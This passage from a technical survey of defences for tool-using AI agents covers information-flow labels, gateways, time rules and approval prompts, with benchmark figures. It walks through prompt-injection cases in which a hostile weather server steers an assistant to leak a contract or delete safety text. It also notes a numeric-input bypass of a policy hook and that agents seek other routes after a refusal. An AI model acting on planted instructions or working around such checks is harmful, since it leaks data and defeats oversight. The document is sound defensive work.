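| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

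DRIFT makes a plan at the start but can revise it during the task. Progent also updates its permissions, but it often blocked tools that the agent needed later. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time without a defence, 1.7% with Progent, 0.8% with DRIFT and never with CaMeL. CaMeL's zero is weak evidence of its security, since an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker few opportunities.

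The losses could be smaller in an office, because Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, while the firm's assistant could ask the employee about an unfamiliar address. The models they tested are also old, although a better model would not help if the rules forbid a call that the task needs.

Letting the planning model approve certain untrusted values before it reads them can recover some tasks. Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, can do this. It completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Without these advance approvals, its total fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

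Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about where the account number came from could not detect this, because the number came from the file the user had chosen. A fixed list of payees would have blocked both payments, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier.

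The usual safeguard for new payees and new recipients is to ask a person, which works better if the questions are rare. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. After Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent work freely within fixed limits, the number of requests fell by 84%. The firm could similarly let mail go to known addresses without approval and ask the employee only about new ones, showing the full address.

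## Rules on data class and time

A rule that checks only recipients lets any document go to a permitted address. To prevent this, the firm can give each piece of data a sensitivity level, or data class, and limit which destinations may receive each level.

### Sensitivity levels and the flow rule

Metere's scheme for admitting tool servers includes a ladder of levels. Each level has a rank, and an organisation can use its own names for them:

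| Rank | Default name | Healthcare name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | Public |
| 1 | Internal | Internal |
| 2 | Confidential | Protected health information |
| 3 | Restricted | Sensitive health information |
| 4 | Restricted-plus | Research under embargo |
| 5 | Sensitive compartmented information | None |

Data at level *r* may flow to a destination at level *s* only if

rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).

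The rule goes back to a 1973 report by D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula for MITRE, a US research organisation. In their model, people cannot read data above their clearance, and a program that has read secret data cannot write to a less secret place. The limit on writing applies even if the person running the program is allowed to see the data. Without this limit, a hostile program run by a general could copy the general's secrets into a public file. The steered assistant could leak the contract in the same way, because the employee is allowed to read it.

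When a program combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into *z*, the result takes the higher level:

rank(*z*) = max(rank(*x*), rank(*y*)).

Suppose the client contract is confidential (rank 2) and Weather's forecast is public (rank 0). An email that draws on both has rank max(2, 0) = 2. The firm clears its staff for rank 2 and unknown outside addresses for rank 0:

| Content of the email | Rank | To a colleague (2) | To an outside address (0) |
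|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| The contract | 2 | Allow | Refuse |
| A summary of both | 2 | Allow | Refuse |

If the host compares levels for each recipient, the theft of the contract fails because the recipient's level, 0, is below the contract's level, 2. Metere's software checks levels only for whole servers, and Mail has clearance for confidential data, so a call to Mail passes whoever the recipient is. Metere leaves checking the content of calls to other software and lists separate levels for individual tools as future work.

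A single ladder of ranks also can't keep one client's contracts from another. To send a client a contract to sign, the firm must clear that client's address for rank 2, and the address could then receive every other client's contract too. Labels that list the permitted readers, as in CaMeL, avoid this.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted sources

Sensitivity labels limit leaks, but Weather's text could do other harm, such as leading the assistant to delete the contract. The flow rule would not block that call, because deleting a file sends nothing outside the firm.

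A separate label can record whether data came from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that keep data from one request to the next, traces this idea to the security researcher Kenneth Biba. Under Biba's rule, data that an untrusted party may have influenced (low-integrity data) should not affect actions that require trustworthy input. Anything based on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Any call the model chooses after reading Weather's text is therefore untrusted, and the host can refuse it if it would delete files.

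Each label also catches cases that the other misses. If the employee picks the wrong file and asks the assistant to send it to a supplier, the request comes from a trusted source, but the sensitivity label shows that the supplier is not allowed to read the file.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use both labels in two policies. An action with serious consequences, such as deleting a file, requires a trusted context. A call that sends data out requires either a trusted context or recipients who may all read the data. For an outside address that may read only public data, the results are:

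| What the model has read | Delete a file | Email the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public data | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted, confidential data | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted, public data | Refuse | Allow |
| Untrusted, confidential data | Refuse | Refuse |

The second row is more permissive than Bell and LaPadula's rule. It lets an employee deliberately send a confidential document to a new client, assuming nobody has steered the assistant, but it also lets the employee send the wrong file by mistake. Under the third row, Weather can still make the assistant send a stranger a false message if the message is classed as public. A firm that worries about either case can require both conditions for email, but it will then refuse more legitimate mail.

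### How FIDES tracks labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put these ideas into a working agent at Microsoft. Their system, FIDES, keeps a label for the model's context and a label for every value that a tool returns. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send Thursday's forecast to a colleague and, if it will rain, to write "postponed" in the site-visit plan:

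1. The request enters the context as trusted and public.
2. The model calls Weather, which returns the forecast and an instruction to mail out the contract. The host marks the reply as untrusted and public.
3. This label is more restrictive than the context's, so FIDES stores the reply in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model calls Mail with the colleague's address as the recipient and the variable as the text. Ordinary software checks the labels before the call goes out. The model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, so a policy can allow the call even though the text is untrusted.
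5. To find out about the rain, the model passes the variable to a separate language model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no.
6. The first model reads the answer. The answer's label shows that it came from an untrusted source but carries only one bit. The policy can accept so little untrusted data, so the model may update the plan.

The weather server can still give a false answer about rain, but an answer of "yes" cannot contain an instruction to open the contract. The colleague receives the planted sentence along with the forecast, and the colleague's own assistant may read it later, so that assistant needs the same protection.

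CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data, whereas FIDES chooses one step at a time. FIDES can also open a variable and read the full text when a task requires it. The context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks later calls that need a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, where the model could still open variables and continue. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

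The zero depends heavily on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. A firm does not have a list of the attacks it will face. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a firm would label its data correctly.

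FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks was that it completed more tasks, 50% compared with 42% when averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. Without checks, the basic agent completed 84%. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate refusals. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

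In the published FIDES algorithm, the program that runs the agent checks the policy before each tool call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) objects that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model, so an attacker could persuade the model not to enforce the policy, but this does not match the algorithm. The model does decide which variables to open, but a bad decision makes the policy stricter.

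A more serious gap is that Costa and colleagues assume tool descriptions are trustworthy, but a malicious server such as Weather writes its own. Their formula for labelling the model's output has a term for the tool definitions, so the firm could mark Weather's description as untrusted. The context would then be untrusted from the start, and the policy would refuse every serious action. The firm would do better to write its own description of the forecast tool and keep Weather's version away from the model.

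### Successors to FIDES

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the model the policies and labels so that it can plan around them. The model can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes the data count as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. One endorsement also covers everything in the email, so a user who skims the list and misses a planted eleventh job approves that job too.

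*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to agents that run shell commands. Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so FLOWSH tracks which files and network addresses the command uses and adds their labels as it runs. It holds back changes to files until the command finishes, and checks each network request before sending it. Even a request that only reads a page counts as sending data, because its address can contain stolen data.

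Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. As a worst case, they assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read planted text. All 51 attacks succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH, even with nobody available to approve or deny requests.

Without approvals, FLOWSH completed all 24 runs of tasks that did not combine untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. It completed 21 of those 27 when a simulated user made perfect approval decisions. Much of the work of the firm's assistant combines both kinds of data, for example when it answers a stranger's email using an internal document.

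*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other systems related to FIDES. SPIDES labels parts of web pages, and multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data in messages between agents. Prudentia and FLOWSH assume, as FIDES does, that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so neither fully defends against a malicious server.

### Who assigns the labels

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most published systems leave labelling to the developer or administrator who sets the agent up. For the firm's assistant, an administrator could mark everything from Weather as untrusted in one line. Files is harder to label because it holds both press releases and contracts, and documents from both outsiders and staff.

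Existing records can supply some labels. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The sharing settings in Files could similarly supply each document's readers, but the labels would repeat any mistake in those settings. If somebody has shared a contract with the whole firm by mistake, its label will let the whole firm read it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explores having a language model label the tools. In its sample output, a tool for reading notes gets a low sensitivity level, along with a warning that nobody has reviewed the notes' contents. A single label is too coarse for this tool, because a note may contain a password. The labelling model also works from the tool's description, so Weather could word its description to get the best label.

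Servers could also label their own replies. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that MCP's annotations are too few and too optional for this, and proposes that every server state how confidential and how trustworthy its data is. The proposal makes sense for Files, which the firm controls. But Weather would call its own forecasts trustworthy, and the paper accepts that an open market would need a way to verify these labels, such as certification.

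A host that is unsure how to label a server's replies can give them all the strictest label that any of them might need. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tried this with a tool that handled data of mixed sensitivity. The strict label blocked all three attempts to publish public data, whereas labels set for each call let two of the three through. Three attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but if the firm marked everything in Files as confidential, the assistant would likewise be unable to send out a press release.

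### What happens when the model paraphrases

Once the model has read the contract, everything it writes is labelled confidential, including a summary, a translation or a single figure. The label does not depend on the wording, so it covers a summary in new words, which a filter that searches outgoing mail for sentences from the contract would miss. A summary of untrusted text likewise remains untrusted.

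This works only if the host applies the label to everything the model writes. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a runtime that checks labels when one tool passes data to another through a handle. Once the model has read the plain text, it can copy that text into an ordinary argument without the label. In the tests, returning only handles for classified data prevented this, provided the model could not get the same text another way.

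*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the event to try to identify which text influenced a call. It compares the meaning of the untrusted text with that of the call. If they don't match, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. This can catch text that redirects the agent even when none of the text's own words appear in the result.

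On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and their FIDES baseline 0.522. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The gap overstates the weakness of FIDES. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a detector of known paths between tools, but in the original design any call the model chooses after reading untrusted text is untrusted, whether or not the text influenced it. This design accepts many false alarms so that FIDES can refuse a call in time. NeuroTaint is more precise, but it runs only after the contract has been sent.

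### How a session drifts to the highest level

Under these rules a label can only become stricter, which leads to what researchers call label creep. If an employee looks at the contract at nine, the context is still labelled confidential at eleven, so the host will refuse to send an unrelated reply to a public enquiry.

A context can quickly stop being public. If each request independently has a 10% chance of involving a confidential document, the chance that the context is still public after *n* requests is 0.9^*n*, which is 35% after ten requests and 12% after twenty.

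In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task. The simulation used no language model; each agent kept the strictest label it had received, and the researchers measured the share of tool calls with a high label. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered this share in every arrangement tested. Using more agents and letting them communicate directly also lowered it, because fewer agents then handled data only to pass it on. However, direct communication adds connections to monitor, and even the best arrangement did not eliminate label creep. Gregory and colleagues have not yet tested these findings on real agents.

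The firm could follow this advice by using one assistant for confidential documents and another for public enquiries, starting a new conversation for each task, or hiding confidential text in variables, as FIDES can do. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in their experiments, so their results do not show how well hiding confidential data would work.

A firm will eventually have to lower a label, for instance when it publishes a figure from a confidential report. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, an application can mark a result as public after selecting only approved fields. According to the paper, changing the label does not remove secret content, so the safety of this step depends on the code that selects the fields. Kolluri and colleagues ask the user to approve each call instead of letting users lower the sensitivity of data in general, because whether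 a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion.

### Working hours

The simplest time rule limits the hours when an agent may use a tool. Administrators can set such limits in the tool registry that Narajala and colleagues proposed. Their sample policy lets analysts use a text summariser up to 1,000 times a day, within a daily window that closes at 17:00 UTC. The time zone matters because 17:00 UTC is noon in New York in winter.

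A time rule like this stops a thief who tries a stolen token at three in the morning, and an agent left running overnight, when nobody would notice odd behaviour. If the firm allows mail only from nine to five on weekdays, the assistant can send it during 40 of the week's 168 hours. The rule would block 76% of an attacker's attempts if they were spread evenly over the week.

Weather's text takes effect when an employee uses the assistant, which is mostly during working hours, so the rule blocks very few of its attempts. An email that Weather causes at 10:30 on a Tuesday passes the check just as an email the employee wanted would, because the check compares only the time with the permitted hours and ignores what led to the call. An attacker who knows the hours can also write the planted text so that it takes effect only within them. The rule also inconveniences honest users, since an employee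 who needs to reach a client at six has to find another way.

### Freshness

Freshness rules limit how long a permission or a message remains usable. Narajala and colleagues' registry issues a short-lived credential for each approved request, so a credential copied from yesterday's log no longer works. A thief who acts within seconds could still use a copy, so each message can also carry a random number that the receiver accepts only once.

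The receiver has to store each message's number until the message expires. AttestMCP keeps messages valid for 30 seconds and stores up to 1,000 numbers, so if a server sends more than about 33 messages a second, the receiver discards the oldest numbers before their messages expire. An attacker could then send one of those messages again.

Checking permissions at each call catches any changes. Narajala and colleagues' registry looks up the agent, the policy and the tool's current trust score before it issues a credential. The score falls when somebody discovers a vulnerability in the tool's software. If an administrator removes an agent's access, the agent's next request fails. FLOWSH similarly limits a user's approval of a blocked network request to one destination and one command, so later commands cannot reuse it.

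None of this affects the theft of the contract, because the host makes the call at that moment, with a new token, an unused number and a permission that is still in force. Repeated checks also miss a server that later becomes malicious, unless something they examine has changed. Metere's host checks Weather's signed statement before every call, but the statement does not change when Weather begins to plant instructions.

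### Rules that depend on history

The most useful time rule against steering concerns what has already happened in the conversation. A firm can close outside sending once the assistant has read confidential data. FLOWSH's standard policy is less strict and closes it only after the agent has read both confidential and untrusted data:

1. The employee asks for the forecast, and the model reads Weather's reply. The context is now untrusted but public, so outside mail remains open.
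2. The planted text leads the model to read the contract. The context is now untrusted and confidential, and outside mail closes.
3. The model tries to mail the contract to the attacker. The host refuses, or asks the employee.

The result is the same if the employee opens the contract first and asks about the weather later. Until both have happened, the assistant either has nothing confidential to leak or has read nothing that could steer it. The host does not have to recognise the planted text as an attack or work out whether it caused the call. If Weather's text arrives in a tool description, though, the host must treat the context as untrusted from the moment it loads the description.

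Kim and colleagues note that a firm can choose the stricter version, which blocks sending outside the firm to anyone not allowed to read the data, even in a trusted context. This also catches the model's own mistakes, but the host would then need approval for more of the employee's legitimate mail.

Labels record what kind of data the model has read, but not which steps it has taken. *APPA* (2026) therefore keeps a separate log of events, and its rules can require that an event has or has not happened before a call. When a task splits into branches, each branch has its own label but all of them share the log, so a branch that never read the contract can still write to outsiders, and a rule that allows only one payment per task covers every branch.

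*Agenra* has a rule of this type that requires a review between reading a document and emailing it. The rule can cover every earlier call in the session or only the calls that produced the data in the email. Suppose a manager reviews one document, and the assistant then combines it with a second that nobody has reviewed. The rule may be satisfied because the log contains a review, but the combined text still has the second document's confidential label. The firm therefore needs to check both the call history and the data's label.

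An attacker can also spread the theft across conversations. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory on the first day and puts it in a report on the fourth. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES discards its labels when a run ends, so the agent would retrieve the forecast without its label. MemLineage stores the label with each memory entry, and FLOWSH stores it with each file. If the firm's assistant keeps notes, it needs to store a label with each one. Otherwise, planted text could make the assistant save the contract's terms as a note in one conversation and email the note out in the next, when sending outside the firm is allowed again.

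## Where the checks run and what each one stops

A policy enforcement point is a program that intercepts each call and lets it through only if the policy allows it. The firm could put one in the host, in a gateway in front of all the tool servers, or in each tool server. Several enforcement points can share one set of rules. *Mandato* (2026), a design for an MCP gateway, does this by having a separate program, the policy decision point, decide whether to allow each call.

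### What the host, the gateway and the server can check

The three places have different information about the same call:

| | Host | Gateway | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Available in full | Available only if the host sends it | Available only if the host sends it |
| The source of an argument | Available if the host labels what the model reads | Partly available, from earlier results that passed through the gateway | Not available |
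| The final destination | The address in the call | The address in the call | Where the server really sends the data |
| How a call can avoid the check | Another program uses the same service with its own credentials | The host connects to a server directly or starts one locally | The data leaves through a different server |

The host has the most information about why a call was made. It receives the employee's words and assembles everything the model reads, so it can label the context and record where each argument came from. But it cannot track a call after sending it. Suppose the assistant writes to projects@firm.example, a mailing list that includes an outside contractor. The host can tell that the address is internal, but the membership list is stored in Mail.

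A gateway handles the tool lists, calls and results of every server behind it. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven such products, including one from Amazon. A gateway could record that the assistant has read a contract from Files and a forecast from Weather, and then block mail to outside recipients. However, it does not receive the employee's request or any text the employee pasted into the conversation, so it often cannot determine whether the employee or Weather supplied a recipient.

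Mail receives only the calls made to it. It can check the employee's identity and each call's full arguments, but it has no record that the assistant is also connected to Weather.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested how consistently one policy works across different interception points. Shaw's own software, Oathpost, can intercept calls in a wrapper inside the agent's program, in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call, in an MCP gateway, and in a web proxy. All four use the same decision point. In all 1,865 comparisons where the hook, gateway or proxy could supply the facts a rule needed, its decision matched the wrapper's.

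They often could not pass on those facts. The gateway could not carry 1,195 of 1,540 test cases, though Shaw attributes 878 of these to how the tests configured it. When a call arrives without a destination, Oathpost treats a destination rule as "not applicable" and allows the call. An administrator could therefore write a list of permitted destinations, enforce it at a gateway that has no rules for finding each tool's destination, and get no control over destinations. The firm would have this problem if its gateway had no rule identifying the "to" field of Mail's sending tool as a destination.

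### Calls that avoid a check

A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. If an employee installs a tool server on a laptop, the host exchanges messages with it on that machine, so those messages never reach the gateway. A host can also connect directly to a remote server if it has the address.

*Mandato* prevents direct connections by having each remote server accept only the gateway's certificate. This works for Mail and Files, which the firm controls, but not for local servers that employees have downloaded. For those, the firm has to restrict which servers the host may start. The NSA also advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for unauthorised MCP servers.

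A server that bypasses the gateway can weaken the checks on all the others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system present at only some steps cannot build the history that later decisions need. If Weather ran locally while Mail and Files stayed behind the gateway, the gateway would have no record that the assistant had read untrusted text from it. A rule that blocks outside mail after the assistant has read both untrusted and confidential data would then never take effect.

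Checks in the host fail differently, because a script on the same machine that holds a copy of the employee's token can call Mail without involving the host. A check inside Mail would still apply to the script, but it would not cover a document that leaves through Files. Agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. So if Mail refuses to send the contract, the steered assistant may try sharing it from Files.

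An enforcement point can also fail to consult the decision point. Shaw found that Oathpost's hook could not process whole numbers of 2^53 or more, so it never consulted the decision point for calls that contained one. Under the default setting, the hook returned no decision, and the call continued to the coding agent's own permission process. An agent could therefore bypass the policy by adding one such number to its arguments. Microsoft's draft gateway specification requires every component to refuse the call when an error occurs. This prevents the bypass, but a fault in the gateway can then stop everyone's work.

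### Layers with few defences

*MCP-DPT* lists 49 attacks on MCP systems and assigns each to the layer that could stop it earliest. It then works out which attacks each of 13 existing defences could address. The best result for any single defence differs widely between layers:

| Layer | Highest share of attacks addressed | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and supply chain | 100% | ToolHive |
| Tool server | 50% | MCP-Guardian, ToolHive |
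| Network | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| Client library | 36% | MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP |

The study's text describes the network layer as almost undefended, with every defence except MCP-Gateway at 0%, but its table lists two others at 25% and ten at 0%. These figures overstate the practical gap because the study covers only products made for MCP, and ordinary or mutual TLS already protects against someone who intercepts the connection.

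The weakness at the host is more worrying for the firm, because the host is the best place to find out where an argument came from, and *MCP-DPT* calls it the last programmable control point before a tool call. A firm that wants protection there may have to build much of it. The percentages count only whether a defence is in a position to address an attack, not how often it succeeds, so ToolHive's 100% does not mean that it stops every attack on a registry.

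### The whole decision as one condition

The firm can combine its checks into one condition. With ∧ meaning "and", the rule for a call is

allow = server admitted ∧ claims valid ∧ tool allowed ∧ destination allowed ∧ time allowed ∧ data class allowed.

Every part must be true, and any part the software cannot evaluate must count as false. Oathpost's "not applicable" result does the opposite.

Consider six calls:

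- Someone redirects the host to a false Mail server.
- A fault in the host attaches a token for Weather to a call to Mail. (Suppose that Weather now uses access tokens instead of an API key.)
- The assistant emails the confidential client contract to a supplier. The supplier is on the list of permitted recipients but has clearance only for public data.
- The assistant copies the contract to an outside storage service that the firm uses and has cleared for confidential data, but the account belongs to an attacker.
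- At 23:00, the assistant emails a public forecast to a client on the list. The firm allows outside mail only from nine to five.
- At 10:30 on a Tuesday, an employee asks the assistant to add the forecast to the site-visit plan. Text from Weather leads it to delete the plan's safety instructions as well.

The table gives the result of each check in order, with a dash for checks that no longer matter:

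| Call | Server | Claims | Tool | Destination | Time | Data class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Mail server | Fail | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weather's token at Mail | Pass | Fail | – | – | – | – |
| Contract to the supplier | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Contract to the attacker's account | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | – | – |
| Forecast sent at night | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | – |
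| Harmful change to the plan | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The false server cannot prove that it is Mail, and the token for Weather has the wrong audience. The contract is too sensitive to email to the supplier. The destination check would have stopped that email earlier if the supplier had not been on the list of allowed destinations.

The destination rule blocks the copy to the attacker's account only if it checks the account as well as the storage company's network address. The data class check would not catch the copy, because the firm has cleared that company for confidential data.

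The change to the plan passes every check. Files is genuine, the token is valid, and the assistant may edit documents. The plan is in the employee's own project folder, the edit happens during working hours, and no confidential data moves to a less secure location. A separate rule on trusted sources could block the edit because the model had read Weather's text, but it would also block the edit the employee wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a similar problem without an attacker, in which agents stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than the user intended.

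SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by Kale, proposes two remedies for calls nobody asked for. In one, software outside the model signs a hash of the user's request together with the operation it requires, and the tool refuses any other operation. This would stop the contract from being stolen when the user asks about the weather, because that request does not require sending mail. It would not protect the plan, because the employee asked for an edit and the hash does not specify which lines may change.

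The other remedy splits a serious action into a draft and a separate step that commits it, optionally with a person's approval. The employee could then notice the missing safety instructions if the screen shows the deletion and they read it. If Files also keeps old versions, somebody can restore the text later, though perhaps not before the site visit.

No single place can evaluate the whole condition well. The host has to check the server's identity, because a false server will not report itself. The host is also the only place with access to everything the model has read. Mail has to check the claims itself, because a thief with a stolen token would bypass the firm's host. A gateway can check tools, destinations and times.

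### Restrictions along a chain of agents

The condition covers one agent, but the assistant may pass work to others. Suppose it delegates the site-visit plan to a project agent, which delegates the editing to a filing agent that can read and write in Files. If text from Weather has steered the assistant, the filing agent may receive a harmful instruction from the project agent, which it trusts, and the filing agent's own credentials will still be valid.

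Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model for passing restrictions along such a chain. Let *D* be everything the filing agent may do under this delegation. It can never exceed what each earlier agent was able to pass on. The operations that the agent may use at a given moment are

*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*,

where *C* is what the policy allows for this branch of the work in its current state, and *K* is what it allows given the reported condition of the agent and of those above it in the chain. The sign ∩ keeps only the operations that all three sets contain, so *E* can shrink below *D* but never grow beyond it.

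Suppose *D* = {read, write}. If a monitor reports that the assistant's condition has degraded, a policy can block writing but still allow reading. *E* then becomes {read}, although the filing agent's credentials haven't changed. The system also refuses to write if the report on the assistant is missing or too old.

A restriction on one agent can also affect the agents above it. If the filing agent reads planted text in a document, the policy can put that branch into a "jail" mode that allows only a few safe operations. It can also recheck any action by the project agent or the assistant that depends on the branch. Unlike revoking the assistant's certificate, this lets the assistant's unrelated tasks continue.

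Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples but have not tested it on agents. They also assume that every call passes through an enforcement point and that some other system reports when an agent's condition changes. The firm could avoid the need to detect attacks by treating any contact with untrusted text as such a change, but its agents would then lose write access after almost every weather forecast they read.

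### Delay and upkeep

On one laptop, Shaw measured how long each enforcement point took to return a decision. The median was 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper inside the agent's program, 43.9 for the hook, 54.7 for the web proxy and 91.8 for the MCP gateway. In a task with 20 calls, the gateway would add about one second more than the wrapper (20 × 52.3 milliseconds). Users would hardly notice the extra second next to the time the model takes. Shaw thinks the test set-up probably inflated the figures for everything except the wrapper.

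Keeping the rules up to date is probably the bigger burden. Somebody has to add new clients to the list of recipients, label new document stores, and review tools when a server changes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which also depends on fixed limits, as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Out-of-date rules block legitimate work, which pushes administrators to loosen them or employees to work around them.

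### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Asking the employee about doubtful calls reduces the need for detailed rules. But people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, which uses a classifier to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

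The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its feature does better. Its usage data supports the same conclusion, with real users approving 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people give more thought to one question about a whole task than to dozens about its steps.

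*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance protects people better. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Some approved each action individually, some relied on automated review, and some chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. All supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

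Rules set in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with a prompt for every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked.

In Yan's study, having people approve every action gave the best protection, slightly ahead of automated review, but in Anthropic's, people did far worse than the classifier. Session length may explain part of the difference, since Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. If so, the firm can rely on human approval for rare decisions but not for routine ones.

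Approval also fails when the prompt omits important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

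Users who switch on automatic approval may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can limit the damage when a long task goes wrong, but it comes too late to stop a single email containing the contract.

### The case for and against a central gateway

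The case for a gateway is strongest in large organisations. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one in production in front of dozens of servers. Before that, each team set up its own access control. Some servers had none, some used one API key for all callers, and others used full OAuth. When an employee left, somebody had to contact every team to remove that person's access. The gateway provides one place to revoke access and one log of who called which tool.

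A gateway also covers hosts that the firm cannot add its rules to, such as Claude Desktop and Cursor, because the firm can make Mail and Files accept connections only from the gateway.

The main objection to a gateway is that it concentrates risk. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway stores users' access tokens and gives their programs a session handle instead. It also holds the API keys for services that do not support OAuth. This keeps credentials off employees' machines, but an attacker who took over the gateway could act as any logged-in employee in every connected service.

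This makes the gateway a deputy too, with rights that many of its callers lack. Kumar and colleagues address this by checking that a user is allowed to use a shared service account before the gateway attaches the account's credential. The check stops an employee who lacks a permission, as in the payroll case, but it does not stop Weather from stealing the contract.

Gateways are also still immature. Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any deployment with more than a handful of servers and writes that Microsoft and the NSA independently reached the same conclusion. But in its own guidance, the NSA describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution in using them, especially with sensitive data.

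The other difficulty is that a gateway lacks the information to recognise a steered call. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that MCP is most defensible in production when firms pair it with explicit controls in the host. This is good advice for the firm in the example, which wrote its own host and has only three servers. The host has better information than a gateway, so adding a gateway would provide little extra protection against Weather. A gateway would become worthwhile if the firm added many more servers or let employees use other hosts. Even then, Mail and Files should keep checking tokens and employees' rights themselves, so that a mistake at the gateway does not open every mailbox and document.
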